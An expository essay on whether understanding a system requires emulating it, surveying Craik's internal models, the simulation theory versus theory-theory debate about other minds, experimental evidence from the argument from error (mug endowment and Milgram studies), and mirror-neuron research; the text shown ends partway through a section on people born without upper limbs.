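# Does Understanding a System Require Emulating It? Simulation and Analogy in Human Thought, and Their Reach to Machine Learning

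## What does it mean to understand a system by emulating it?

To emulate a system is to answer questions about it by running a process whose steps correspond to the system's own. According to an old idea in philosophy and psychology, people understand much of the world by doing this in their heads. The main alternative is that they reason from general knowledge about a system. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how much people rely on each. They also disagree about two stronger claims: that understanding a system requires emulating it, and that emulating a system is enough to understand it.

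A chess player can try to predict her opponent's next move by asking what she would play from the other side of the board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes how she imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making machinery to choose a move, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She needs no stored facts about what makes chess players tick, because "we just do the ticking for them". She could also work from general rules. If she knows that players of this strength nearly always recapture a lost piece, and that this opponent avoids exchanging queens, she can predict the reply without choosing a move herself. Both methods may give the same prediction, so one correct guess doesn't show which she used.

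The philosopher Robert Gordon traces the idea to David Hume and Adam Smith's eighteenth-century writing on sympathy. The modern version, which is about thought in general and not only how we understand other people, starts with a book by the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. According to the Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914*, he wrote it during the Second World War, while he was also studying how people operate military control panels and cockpits.

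Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, hypothesized that thought runs a "small-scale model" of external reality. Someone who designs a bridge in her head translates the bridge and the train crossing it into symbols, derives further symbols from these, and translates the result back into a verdict on whether the bridge will hold. Craik compared this process to machines such as Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely follows the height of the tide at a given place. The predictor looks nothing like the sea, but Craik counts it as a model because it has a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it works in the same way as the tide in the respects that matter at the moment. People use models because they are cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. The designers of the *Queen Mary*, for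 example, used a model in a tank.

Craik called the anatomical and electrical evidence from the nervous system scanty, and he granted that any working model is an analogy that must break down somewhere because it differs from its object. A larger problem is that his proposal covers too much. He counts a calculating machine that works out the strains in a bridge as a model, and also reasoning with words and numbers. His account therefore does not distinguish the chess player who imagines being in the opponent's seat from the one who applies rules. Later philosophers had to make that distinction.

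### The aeroplane in the wind tunnel

*Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols, 1992) uses an aeroplane to illustrate the difference between emulating a system and applying a theory of it. An engineer who wants to know how a newly built plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics. Or she can build a model, put it in a wind tunnel and watch. She still needs some theory to know which properties of the plane to copy (the shape of the wing, not the colour of the seats), but she gets her answer mainly by observing the model.

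When the engineer tries to make the prediction in her head, she can memorise the textbook, perhaps so well that she no longer notices herself using it. She can also imagine the model in the tunnel, but then she has no real model to observe. Stich and Nichols conclude that stored information about planes must be guiding her imagination, since otherwise a correct prediction "would be magic". Someone predicting another person, however, does have a real specimen of the right kind, her own mind. She might run it on pretend beliefs and desires while keeping its output disconnected from action. The simulation theory of other minds holds that people predict one another in this way, which Stich and Nichols doubted. Their point about the plane holds whether or not they were right about people. A vivid mental picture of a machine at work may only illustrate an answer that stored knowledge has already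 supplied.

Mental simulation is emulation in a person's head, whether or not the person experiences it as imagery. Reuse is mental simulation that runs on the same mechanism the person uses to do the thing herself, as when the chess player predicts her opponent's move with the mechanism she uses to choose her own. Theory-based understanding means reaching answers about a system from stored general knowledge of it, without running its steps. For understanding other people, Stich and Nichols, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, describe this knowledge as an internally represented body of information about psychological processes, and they allow that some of it may be misinformation. Two systems have an input-output match when they produce the same responses, whether or not they take the same steps. A list of an opponent's replies to every position she has ever faced would match her play over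 those positions, and someone could use it without simulating anything.

Stored knowledge and emulation can also work together, so the boundary between them is less clear than the aeroplane example suggests. A weather program, for instance, uses the laws of physics to calculate the state of the atmosphere an hour from now, and from that the state an hour later. The philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguishes simulation that replicates a process from computer modelling that only describes one, a distinction that Herschbach (2008) sets out and applies in *The Concept of Simulation in Control-Theoretic Accounts of Motor Control and Action Perception*. The weather program describes the states of the atmosphere without entering similar states itself, whereas a scale model of the solar system replicates the relative sizes and orbits of the planets. Herschbach argues that forward models, which are learned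 internal models that predict the body's next state from its present state and a command, describe the body without replicating it. Emulation is broader than Goldman's replication. It includes the weather program, provided that the program's successive states correspond to successive states of the atmosphere, but not a forecaster who knows that a falling barometer means rain and predicts it without working through the states in between.

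### Resemblance or reuse

Goldman and another philosopher, Susan Hurley, disagreed about what makes one mental state a simulation of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their dispute with an example in which Lisa sees a yellow banana and someone else, with no banana in view, visualises one. Intuitively, the mental image simulates Lisa's experience. Resemblance alone cannot explain why, because her experience resembles the image just as the image resembles her experience, so her seeing the banana would also count as a simulation of the image. Goldman's answer was that the image is a simulation because one of the functions of visual imagery is to resemble visual experience, whereas seeing does not have the function of resembling images.

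Hurley replied that the repaired definition still lets in too much. A woman called Rosanna, for example, might know an enormous amount about vision, reason extraordinarily well, and produce her image of a banana by reasoning from that knowledge. Her image would resemble Lisa's experience and fulfil its function by doing so, but she would have arrived at it by theory. If this counts as simulation, there is no longer a contrast between simulation and theory. Hurley therefore defined simulation by reuse. Lisa uses her visual mechanism for its primary job, seeing, while the ordinary visualiser uses a mechanism of the same type for a different job, imagining. Rosanna does neither when she produces her image, so the definition excludes it.

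Goldman argues by counterexample that reusing a mental mechanism is not enough for simulation. In his example, someone visualises the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana. He is reusing his visual mechanism, but it would be bizarre to say that his visualising the bridge simulates her seeing the banana. The encyclopedia entry therefore adopts a combined definition, in which the simulating state must resemble the state it simulates and must come from reuse of the same type of mechanism.

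Jane Heal, whose work helped to revive the simulation idea in the 1980s, had already raised a problem for any definition that mentions mechanisms. If the mind had two decision mechanisms that followed exactly the same logical principles, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones, a decision in imagination would go through the same steps as a real decision without reusing anything. Heal concluded that a definition of simulation should not mention mechanisms. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft answered that one mechanism is a simpler assumption than two, and that people's real beliefs plainly affect what they decide in imagination, which would be odd if the mechanisms were separate. In *Reuse and body-formatted representations in simulation theory*, Gallagher objects instead that reuse may be an interesting account of how neural machinery came to serve new tasks, but it does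 not explain how the machinery works.

Currie and Ravenscroft's answer is reasonable as an account of how human brains are built, but it does less to settle what understanding requires. Someone with Heal's two mechanisms would still reach an answer by going through the right steps, and it is hard to see why carrying out those steps in a separate part of the brain would make that person understand any less.

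### The same process, at which level?

Heal's case depends on what "the same steps" means, and the standard tool for analyzing this comes from research on vision. Marr (1982) argued that a complete understanding of any information-processing device covers three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition matches how people expect prices to combine. Buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor sorting them into two piles should change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents numbers and the steps it takes from input to output, such as adding Arabic numerals from the right and carrying. The physical level concerns the material that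 carries out the steps. Marr pointed out that a child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm that the register carries out with wires and transistors.

Whether two systems do the same thing depends on the level at which we compare them. To multiply 17 by 6, Ana splits 17 into 10 and 7, multiplies each by 6 to get 60 and 42, and adds these to get 102. Ben adds up six 17s, passing through 34, 51, 68 and 85 on his way to 102. They do the same thing at the computational level but use different algorithms, so they are prone to different mistakes and are affected differently by harder problems. If Ben loses count and stops one 17 too early, he will answer 85, a mistake Ana won't make because her method doesn't involve counting 17s. Multiplying 17 by 60 takes Ben 59 additions instead of five, but is hardly more work for Ana. A calculator programmed with Ana's method is physically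 different from her but matches her at the algorithmic level, which Ben does not, even though he has the same kind of brain.

Suppose Ben wants to predict Ana's answer. He can do the sum his own way and be right every time. This gives him an input-output match with her, which means only that they agree on what is computed. To predict where she will slow down or go wrong, he needs to emulate her by following her steps. Reuse also requires him to follow them with the same type of mechanism as hers.

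Even at the algorithmic level, whether one process emulates another depends on the purpose. Someone who works out the 42 before the 60 is following Ana's method for most purposes, but not for guessing which number she is muttering two seconds in. A claim of emulation is therefore incomplete until it specifies how finely the steps must correspond. Craik allowed for this when he limited the likeness between model and object to the aspects under consideration at the moment.

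More detail does not always improve understanding, either. Marr gives the example of a bottle of gas, which physicists describe by its temperature, pressure and density rather than with a separate equation for each particle. Someone who tracked every particle would still have to find the relation between pressure and temperature, which is enough by itself to answer most questions about the bottle.

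### Four kinds of understanding

People who ask whether emulating a system brings understanding often mean different things by "understanding". Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, lists prediction, explanation and control among the separate goals of science. When the system is a mind, understanding it can also mean knowing what it is like to be that system.

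Predicting is the least demanding. Roush (2016), in *Simulation and Understanding Other Minds*, observes that a good thermometer lets its owner know the temperature outside without giving her any idea why it is what it is. To explain the cold she has to connect it with the things it depends on, such as the season or the arrival of a cold front. Roush puts this in terms of probability. Let p be the fact that it is cold, q the fact that a cold front has come in, and b(p) the person's belief that it is cold. Her belief has the right sensitivity to q when

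P(b(p) | q) / P(b(p) | not-q) ≈ P(p | q) / P(p | not-q)

The cold front makes about as much difference to whether she believes it is cold as to whether it is cold. She could meet this condition just by relying on a perfect thermometer, since its reading falls when the front arrives. Roush therefore also requires her to have states of her own that relate to her belief as the season, the front and the other factors relate to the temperature, so that she has a working model of these dependencies in herself.

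A person can know how to change a system without being able to explain it. Roush notes that an expert user of a machine may have causal knowledge of it, and be able to apply that knowledge to a new case, without being able to put it into sentences. Knowing what it is like to be a system means knowing it from the inside, such as knowing how the position looks to an opponent who is short of time. Only systems that have experiences can be known this way, which presumably excludes aeroplanes and tides.

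Feeling that one understands a system is different from understanding it. Thompson cites the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding. Kuorikoski (2009) argues in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* that this confusion often distorts judgments of how much understanding scientists get from simulation models. Mental simulation can lead to the same mistake, since imagery can be vivid but wrong.

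The necessity claim and the sufficiency claim take a different form for each of the four.

| Kind of understanding | Necessity claim | Sufficiency claim |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Nobody can tell what the system will do without running its steps. | Whoever runs the steps can tell what the system will do. |
| Explaining | Nobody can tell why the system did one thing and not another without running its steps. | Whoever runs the steps can tell why. |
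| Knowing how to change it | Nobody can tell which alteration would bring about a given result without running the steps. | Whoever runs the steps can tell which alteration would do it. |
| Knowing what it is like | Nobody can know what it is like to be the system without going through a corresponding process. | Whoever goes through such a process knows what it is like. |

If understanding a system means predicting it, the claim that understanding requires emulation is already doubtful. An engineer can predict a plane's behavior from a textbook, and a chess player can predict her opponent's moves from a set of rules, without emulating either. The claim that emulation is enough for understanding is nearly true by definition, as long as the emulation starts from the right inputs and finishes before the system does.

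Emulating a system can make it easier to predict than to explain. An engineer who watches her model stall in the wind tunnel learns that the plane will stall, but she may not know why. In Roush's own example, a person relies on a storm simulation that someone else programmed. If she has no sense of how the simulation reaches its result, she does not understand why the storm will take the path it does. Someone who holds that emulation is sufficient for understanding can reply that neither person ran the steps in her own head, and can limit the claim to mental simulation.

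Whether explanation needs emulation depends on how loosely one reads the word "correspond". Roush holds that theory and simulation both bring understanding through an inner process with the same pattern of dependence as the system. On her view, reuse affects how quickly and accurately a person reaches understanding, and the burden on her, but not whether she reaches it. If every such pattern counts as emulation, then a person who reasons from a good theory is emulating too, and the claim that explanation needs emulation is trivially true. The claim is substantive only if emulation means going through the system's steps at some stated level of detail. If that level is particles, a physicist who uses temperature and pressure to explain why a heated bottle bursts is a counterexample.

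Emulation is useful to someone who wants to change a system because it lets her test changes. In Craik's example of an imagined bridge, she can alter one beam and send the train across again, though she may still need a theory to choose which beam to alter.

The claim that understanding requires emulation looks strongest for knowing what an experience is like, since knowing facts about fear seems a poor substitute for having been afraid. This kind of understanding also takes more than matching a system's steps. Ben could follow Ana's sums with pencil and paper, but to share an opponent's dread of running out of time, he may need to reuse whatever produces dread in him. He is most likely to have the right mechanism when the system he is trying to understand is another person.

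## Do people understand one another by running their own minds in the other's place?

Simulation theory is the view that people understand one another mainly by running their own minds on pretend beliefs and desires. A rival view, called theory-theory, is that people reason instead from a stored body of knowledge about how minds work.

Philosophers of history took up the idea of simulation long before psychologists did. In the 1890s Wilhelm Dilthey argued that scholars of human life can understand an action from the inside, whereas natural scientists explain events from the outside. The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood gave a more definite account in *The Idea of History* (1946), using the example of a historian reading a Roman emperor's edict. She may be able to translate every word without knowing what the emperor was trying to do. To find out, she has to re-enact his thought in her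 own mind by seeing his situation as he saw it, weighing the possible ways of dealing with it, and finding the reasons for choosing this one. Collingwood believed that historians can re-enact only thought, because two people can follow the same argument centuries apart, whereas past sensations are lost.

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1986, in separate articles that each criticized theory-theory. Gordon's article attracted psychologists because it discussed experiments on children. In a classic version, a doll named Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves the ball to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds generally answer correctly that she will look in the basket, but three-year-olds generally don't. A simulationist can say that the younger children fail to set aside what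 they themselves know, while a theory-theorist can say that they haven't yet learned that beliefs can be false. Both theories fit this result and most of the correct predictions that adults make about each other, so much of the later debate has been about mistakes.

### Simulate, introspect, attribute

Alvin Goldman divides the simulation of another person into three stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a man called Tom. Suppose Nadia knows that Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. First, she simulates Tom by imagining that she believes both things, and her own reasoning mechanism produces an imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching television. Then she introspects this new state and recognizes it as a belief, rather than a wish or a fear. Finally, she attributes the belief to Tom. For Goldman, only this attribution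 counts as reading Tom's mind, and the simulation is one of its causes.

Nadia probably doesn't share Tom's view of dogs, so she has to keep her own opinion out of the simulation. Simulationists think people start by assuming that others think as they do and adjust only when they notice a difference. Someone who finds candidate A the obvious choice may expect an acquaintance to vote the same way. If she then recalls things he has said, she can try to imagine voting as a person who would say them. This adjustment takes effort, so people who simulate should often make egocentric errors, attributing their own thoughts and knowledge to others. Adults and children do tend to assume that others know what they know, a mistake psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

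Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who favours theory-theory, objects to the second stage. If people need introspection to read other minds, then introspection should appear before the ability to read other minds, both in childhood and in evolution. There should also be people whose introspection is intact but who cannot tell what others are thinking. He argues that researchers have found neither.

Gordon's version of simulation avoids this objection because it does without introspection. He borrows an observation from the philosopher Gareth Evans, that a man who wants to know whether he believes Manchester is bigger than Sheffield thinks about the two cities rather than looking inside himself. Gordon proposes that people do the same inside a simulation. Nadia imagines being Tom, as an actor becomes a character, and then asks whether Fido enjoys watching television. From Tom's point of view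 Fido does, so she concludes that Tom believes it. Gordon calls this an ascent routine. He also holds that Nadia often doesn't need to judge what Tom believes, because she is already representing his state of mind by taking on his point of view.

Something similar may happen in infants. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who hid a toy in a green box and did not see it move to a yellow one. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, as if they had expected her to search where she had left the toy. Goldman and Jordan suggest that the infants imagine the world from the actor's perspective without judging that she believes anything. They regard this as a more primitive skill than mindreading, though Gordon could presumably count it as mindreading.

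Carruthers doubts that ascent routines extend far beyond belief. Nadia can find out whether Tom believes that it will rain by asking whether it will rain. But it is hard to see which question about the weather would tell her whether he fears that it will rain or is only wondering whether it will.

Simulationists also have difficulty explaining how people recognize forgetting in others. *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is* (Saxe, 2009) gives the example of a man who stops at the gym on his way to work, finds it closed, and remembers that it is a national holiday. Anyone who hears the story understands that he had forgotten, although forgetting doesn't feel like anything, even to him. An observer can simulate him by leaving the holiday out of what she imagines, and she will correctly predict that he drives to the gym. But her simulation would be the same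 for a man who had never heard of the holiday. To conclude that this man forgot, she apparently has to know something about how people lose and recover beliefs.

### Why store laws of decision?

According to theory-theory, this knowledge takes the form of laws that connect mental states with each other, with what people perceive and with what they do. One such law is that if a person wants something and believes a certain action will get it, she will, other things being equal, decide on that action. If Nadia knows that her neighbour wants a newspaper and that he believes the corner shop sells them, she can infer from this law that he will go to the corner shop. People usually cannot state these laws. Theory-theorists disagree about where the laws come from. Some think children work them out from evidence, as scientists do, while others think much of the knowledge is innate.

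Simulationists reply that storing such laws would be wasteful. Nadia already has a mechanism that turns her own wants and beliefs into decisions. If she can feed it her neighbour's wants and beliefs instead, she doesn't need to store separate information about what the mechanism would do.

This argument from economy has some force, but it considers only how much information a person has to store. A simulator also has to work out what to feed in, hold back her own beliefs and preferences, and stop the result from turning into action. And people plainly do learn some generalizations about each other. Someone who knows that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can infer that he is happy without imagining anything. The encyclopedia entry suggests that simulation may still serve as a check on the rule. Jimmy would probably not be happy if he found the dollar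 on the floor after his grandmother had accused him of stealing it. Nobody has a list of all such exceptions, but a person who imagines being Jimmy can spot them as they come up.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that simulation only appears to do without theory. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in the wind has to rely on what he knows about physics, and Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Goldman and Heal answered that a person, unlike a bridge, is built like the person simulating her, so the simulator can run the relevant process without knowing how it works. Frank Jackson objected that the simulator must then at least assume that people are alike, which is itself a piece of theory. But the method can depend on that likeness without its user ever having considered it.

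The reply to Jackson explains how Nadia can simulate Tom without a theory, but whether she is entitled to trust the result depends on what justifies a belief. As Roush explains, Goldman holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so it is enough that people's minds are in fact similar. On a more traditional view, Nadia must be able to give reasons for her belief, and one of them would presumably have to be that she and Tom are similar.

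### Thinking about the same subject

Heal also argues that to predict what someone will conclude, we have to think about the same subject they are thinking about. This argument does not depend on how the brain saves effort. Suppose Nadia's friend believes that a concert ends at half past ten, that the station is forty minutes' walk from the hall, and that the last train leaves at eleven. To predict whether he will expect to miss the train, Nadia has to think about the journey herself and work out whether someone who leaves at half past ten can walk there in time. A theory-theorist could add a law that people usually believe what plainly follows from their other beliefs, but Nadia can't apply it until she has worked out what follows.

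The point also applies to reasoning from evidence. The conclusion a gardener draws from the yellow leaves on her tomato plants depends on what yellow leaves are a sign of, and perhaps on the recent weather and how often she waters them. If other people used a stored theory to predict her conclusion instead of thinking through the evidence themselves, that theory would have to cover tomatoes as well as minds, along with everything else people reason about. Heal concludes that simulation must have a substantial role in how people understand each other. She considers this an a priori truth and thinks it is a confusion to wait for experiments to establish it.

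Roush accepts something close to this for cases where someone knows another person's premises and wants to know his conclusion. She says the most efficient method is to assume he is rational and reason from the premises oneself. She counts this as simulation because it uses the same equipment that people use to form their own beliefs.

Even so, the argument does not show that Nadia emulates her friend's thinking step by step. She has to get from his premises to his conclusion, but he may count forward on his watch while she subtracts. Similarly, Ben could predict Ana's answer to a multiplication without using her method. By following her friend's reasons, Nadia can explain why he leaves the concert early, but she may not be able to tell how long he will take to decide or where he might make a mistake. If she only needs a prediction, she can sometimes skip the reasoning altogether, for example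 by using a reliable answer book to predict what a good mathematician will conclude.

Heal limits her claim to rational links between states that have content, meaning that they are about something. If someone wants sushi and believes he can order it by calling a certain restaurant, he has a reason to call, and another person can appreciate that reason by imagining having the same want and belief. If he has taken a drug, the link between the drug and his next thoughts is merely causal, so predicting them requires information about what the drug does. The same presumably goes for a low mood after a bad night's sleep, for many biases, and for whatever happens in the brain below the level of thoughts. Collingwood similarly excluded sensation from what historians can re-enact. Heal's limit protects her claim from many awkward experimental results, because she never said that people could simulate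 one another's irrational quirks.

### The argument from error

Simulationists who don't accept Heal's limit have more to explain. If a person uses her own mind as a model of someone else's, the model has all the quirks they share, so she should be good at predicting even strange behaviour, as long as she would behave the same way. If she predicts something more sensible than the other person's actual behaviour, she is probably relying on a mistaken theory of how people behave.

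Stich and Nichols first used this argument against simulation theory in 1992. One of their examples was a 1975 experiment in which people took a test and were told that they were unusually good, or unusually bad, at a certain task. The experimenters then explained that the test was bogus, but the participants went on believing their results. When Stich and Nichols described the experiment to a group of their students and asked what would happen, more were wrong than right. Many assumed that the participants would change their minds. The students would presumably have kept believing the false result themselves, so if they had been simulating the participants, they should have predicted this.

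Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, added that such errors run in consistent directions, and compared them to mistakes in everyday physics. Many people think that an inner tube leaving a spiral waterslide will keep curving as it falls. They all err in the same direction because they hold a false theory of motion. If they slid a toy tube down a scale model instead, they might misjudge where it landed, but their errors would scatter around the right answer.

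In one of Saxe's examples from child psychology, a four-year-old and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both see that a bead is moved from the round dish into a bag, but its colour is hidden, and only the child knows that it is green. The experimenter asks the child what colour the adult thinks it is. A child who simulated the adult well would say that the adult doesn't know, while one who simulated badly, by failing to set aside her own knowledge, would say green. The children overwhelmingly said red, and none said yellow. Saxe concludes that they were applying the false rule that someone who doesn't know something must get it wrong.

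Adults usually overestimate how rational other people are, but sometimes they are too cynical. When the psychologists Kruger and Gilovich asked married people how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, both partners tended to take credit and blame equally. Yet each expected the other to claim more of the credit and less of the blame. Students who didn't know the couples expected an even stronger bias. Saxe argues that both kinds of error match what people already believe about minds, that reasoning is mostly sound but other people flatter themselves.

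### Owners, buyers and a coffee mug

The argument from error is easiest to test when people are randomly assigned to one of two roles. *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, 2000) did this using the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you own it. The experimenters randomly divided 61 Cornell students into owners, who each received a university travel mug, and buyers, who did not. At each price from $0 to $10, in 50-cent steps, owners stated whether they would sell their mug and buyers whether they would buy one. The experimenter would pick one of these prices at random and carry out the trades, so the students' answers had real consequences. The students then estimated what the average person in the other role would say.

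| | Actual average | Average estimate by the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price owners would accept | $5.40 | $4.06 |
| Highest price buyers would pay | $1.56 | $2.93 |

Because the roles were assigned at random, the buyers would on average have asked about $5.40 if they had received a mug. A buyer who used her own mind as an accurate model of an owner should therefore have guessed close to that. Both groups knew that owners would ask for more than buyers would pay, but each guessed a price for the other that was too close to its own. Students who set a higher price on the mug also gave higher estimates for the other role. In a second experiment, with 43 students, the errors were about as large when the researchers offered $2 for an accurate estimate, and when the students made their estimate before stating their own price.

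These errors do not clearly favour theory-theory, because simulationists expect this egocentric pull towards one's own price. Some of the students in the first experiment had learned about the endowment effect in a lecture that used a nearly identical mug study, and they did no better than the rest. The researchers did not check how much of the lecture these students remembered, so it is unclear whether they knew the right law and failed to use it. Van Boven and colleagues point out that the students may have expected any gap only because they had noticed that sellers usually name higher prices than buyers, which would be a piece of theory.

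### Wrong inputs or the wrong process?

Simulationists usually reply to the argument from error that the process was right but the inputs were wrong. On this account, the buyer's decision-making mechanism would give the right answer if she fed it the feeling of owning a mug, but she can't produce that feeling by imagining it. In two further experiments that bear on this reply, Van Boven and colleagues had some students act as agents who had $10 to buy a mug from an owner and could keep the change if the owner accepted their offer.

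In one experiment, 11 agents first imagined being owners and stated the lowest price they would accept. Their average was $5.45, but the real owners wanted $7.38. The agents' offers stayed close to their imagined prices, which suggests that they misjudged the owners partly because they misjudged how much they would want if they were owners themselves.

In the other study, all 54 students were agents, and 29 of them received a mug to keep. These 29 imagined a higher selling price for themselves than the agents without mugs ($5.91 against $5.06) and offered more ($6.24 against $5.36). They also expected the owner to want more, but the difference was small ($5.35 against $4.90) and could easily have been due to chance. The owners came from two earlier experiments, in which their average prices were $6.83 and $7.38. Better inputs therefore changed what the students imagined for themselves and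 what they did, which supports the simulationist reply. The evidence that better inputs improved their estimates of someone else's price is weaker, and those estimates stayed well below the real prices. The study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

The mug helped by putting the students in a position close to the owners', which imagination alone had not done. If the inputs to simulation go wrong in this way, simulation will be unreliable whenever the other person is in a state that the simulator can't call up at will. Van Boven and colleagues suspect that hunger, addiction and sexual arousal are especially hard to imagine for people who aren't feeling them.

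Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, extend the reply to biases. They propose that people leave another person's biases out of a simulation because they don't share that person's emotional situation. Their main example is Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which an experimenter told participants to give a learner what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Of the 40 participants, 26 went on to the strongest shock available. Milgram had also described the study to 14 psychology students and asked how many people out of 100 would go that far, and none said more than three. The students were calmly reading a description, whereas many of the participants were under extreme strain, and some had uncontrollable seizures. The students' simulations plausibly lacked the pressure of the situation as an input.

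The reply is less convincing when a bias comes from the way a person reasons. Short and Riggs suggest that a predictor may sometimes reason slowly and carefully while the person she is thinking about reasons quickly and roughly. They may well be right, but then she is using her own mind without emulating his, and better inputs would not correct her error. To make the proposal testable, simulationists would also have to say in advance which biases people will leave out of their simulations.

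In another experiment that Short and Riggs discuss, students said whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought that 60% of their fellow students would agree too, while those who refused thought that only 27% would. This looks like projection, and the same may be true of Milgram's students, who presumably expected that they would refuse to give the shocks. If so, they were wrong about others because they were wrong about themselves. A theory-theorist can accept this too. The social psychologist Daryl Bem observed that people explaining their own actions often make the same errors as observers who only read about those actions, and concluded that both rely on a causal theory of behaviour.

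Projection doesn't explain the results for married couples, who attributed to each other a bias that they did not show themselves. It also doesn't explain the bead results, since the children who said red were not attributing their own belief to the adult. Short and Riggs offer a different explanation of the bead results, combining simulation with the growth of children's processing capacity. Saxe's explanation is simpler, but it requires young children to hold a rule that they must later unlearn.

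### Mixed accounts, and what simulation costs

Most researchers on the question now think that people both simulate and theorize. Nichols and Stich partly withdrew the argument from error in a later book, after noticing that people predict some mental processes much better than others. People are fairly good at predicting what someone will infer from evidence but poor at predicting biased decisions. Nichols and Stich took this as a reason to presume that people simulate where they are accurate and theorize where they are not. Saxe rejects the presumption because people can keep using a rough theory if it is right most of the time. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that someone is simulating. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if Heal is right about which processes people can simulate.

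It is more useful to ask which parts of a prediction come from simulation and which from theory than to ask which side wins, a question Stich and Nichols warn against in a section heading of *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*. A chess player can simulate her opponent's choice and still draw on what she knows of the opponent's habits. Saxe favours an account in which simulation and theory interact in this way. A person needs a theory to work out which of her own beliefs to change when she sets up a simulation, and she may also need it to correct the reasoning that follows. This mixed account is hard to reconcile with the claim that people can predict one another only by simulation, but it is compatible with Heal's argument that they often need to think through the other's reasons.

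Even where both methods would work, a person may have reason to prefer one. Roush thinks simulation is often faster in simple cases because it skips some of the reasoning, but she argues that it carries risks that a theorist avoids. Someone who re-experiences another person's pain feels bad herself, and she can relieve the feeling by helping or by walking away. A nurse who winced along with her patients would be slower to treat them. Simulation also makes people easier to exploit. If how strongly a person feels another's pain determines whether she helps, someone good at faking pain can get what he wants from her. If she treated his pain as one fact among others, she would also consider whether he had a motive to pretend and whether she could spare the help.

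These drawbacks come from reuse, since a person who reasons about pain without redeploying her own pain system does not have to feel any. Heal made a similar point about someone who predicts another person's heart rate by putting her own heart through the same exertion, and joked that it might be better to carry a spare heart. Roush adds that simulation may change what people do later. Dancers rehearse a routine by imagining it or making only token movements, and this makes them more likely to perform it correctly later. If people similarly re-experience the actions of others, they may become more likely to copy them, including the bad ones. Roush offers this as a possibility that researchers should study, and how serious it is depends on how well the brain separates simulated actions from real ones.

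## Can someone who lacks a process still understand it?

If understanding a process requires emulating it, people who lack the process should fail to understand it in others. Psychologists have studied people born without arms, with a paralysed face or without the ability to feel pain, and compared their understanding of actions, expressions and pain with that of other people. Much of this work responds to one theory of how the brain recognises actions.

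### Mirror neurons and direct matching

In 1992 neuroscientists found that some neurons in the premotor cortex of macaque monkeys, an area that helps control movement, fired both when a monkey acted and when it only watched someone else act. Researchers later named them mirror neurons. Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues based the direct-matching hypothesis on this discovery. Suppose a woman watches a man's hand close around an apple. According to the hypothesis, her brain translates the sight into the motor commands she would use for the same movement, although her hand stays still. She knows what she is doing when she grasps things, so she recognises that he is grasping too. This is a case of reuse, since the system that controls her movements also interprets his.

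Rizzolatti's group accepted that people can recognise an action purely by sight, but held that only direct matching gives an immediate grasp of what the action means. On the rival view, sight and memory are enough. The observer's visual system picks out postures and movements, and she recognises an action when these fit a description in her memory. If she sees one hand strumming at the waist while the other presses its fingers at shoulder height, she can recognise guitar playing without covertly simulating the movements.

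A neuron that fires both when a monkey acts and when it watches the same action may not encode the action in the same way each time. In *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor* (Pomper, Shams and colleagues, 2023), two monkeys lifted, twisted or shifted identical-looking objects and watched a person do the same. A neuron might fire most for lifting when the monkey acted but most for twisting when it watched. The two patterns matched at some point in only about 20% of the 177 mirror neurons, though this was more than chance would produce. A 1996 study had reported a match in over 90% of mirror neurons, but it considered only whether a neuron responded to an action, not how strongly.

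If an observer understands an action by producing her own motor version of it, the patterns should match. The results allow for direct matching in a small share of these cells, at least in two monkeys. They don't show whether understanding depends on the cells. Studying people who cannot produce a motor version of the action at all is a better test of that.

### Actions a person has never performed

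A person born without arms has never made an arm movement, and the motor cortex areas that would normally control the arms seem to serve neighbouring body parts instead. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without fully formed upper limbs and 27 controls. None of the eight had ever had phantom sensations of the missing limbs.

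In the first experiment, an actress mimed 20 familiar actions, such as playing the guitar. Participants saw each action in 14 clips of increasing length, from a third of a second to about two and a half seconds, and said after each clip what she was doing. The eight needed slightly fewer clips than the controls to identify an action. The results would be about six times as likely if the eight were at least as good as the controls as they would be if the eight were worse.

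The second experiment used much less detailed displays, in which an actor's body appeared only as 12 moving dots marking his head and main joints. He performed 20 actions with his arms and hands, such as fishing, and 20 that viewers could recognise without seeing the arms, such as walking backwards. Seven of the eight had legs, so the researchers could compare how well each recognised the two kinds of action. These seven did as well as the controls with leg actions but worse with hand actions. When an actor mimed the same hand actions in full view, both groups recognised nearly all of them.

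| Task | Born without upper limbs | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Clips needed to recognise a mimed hand action (median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
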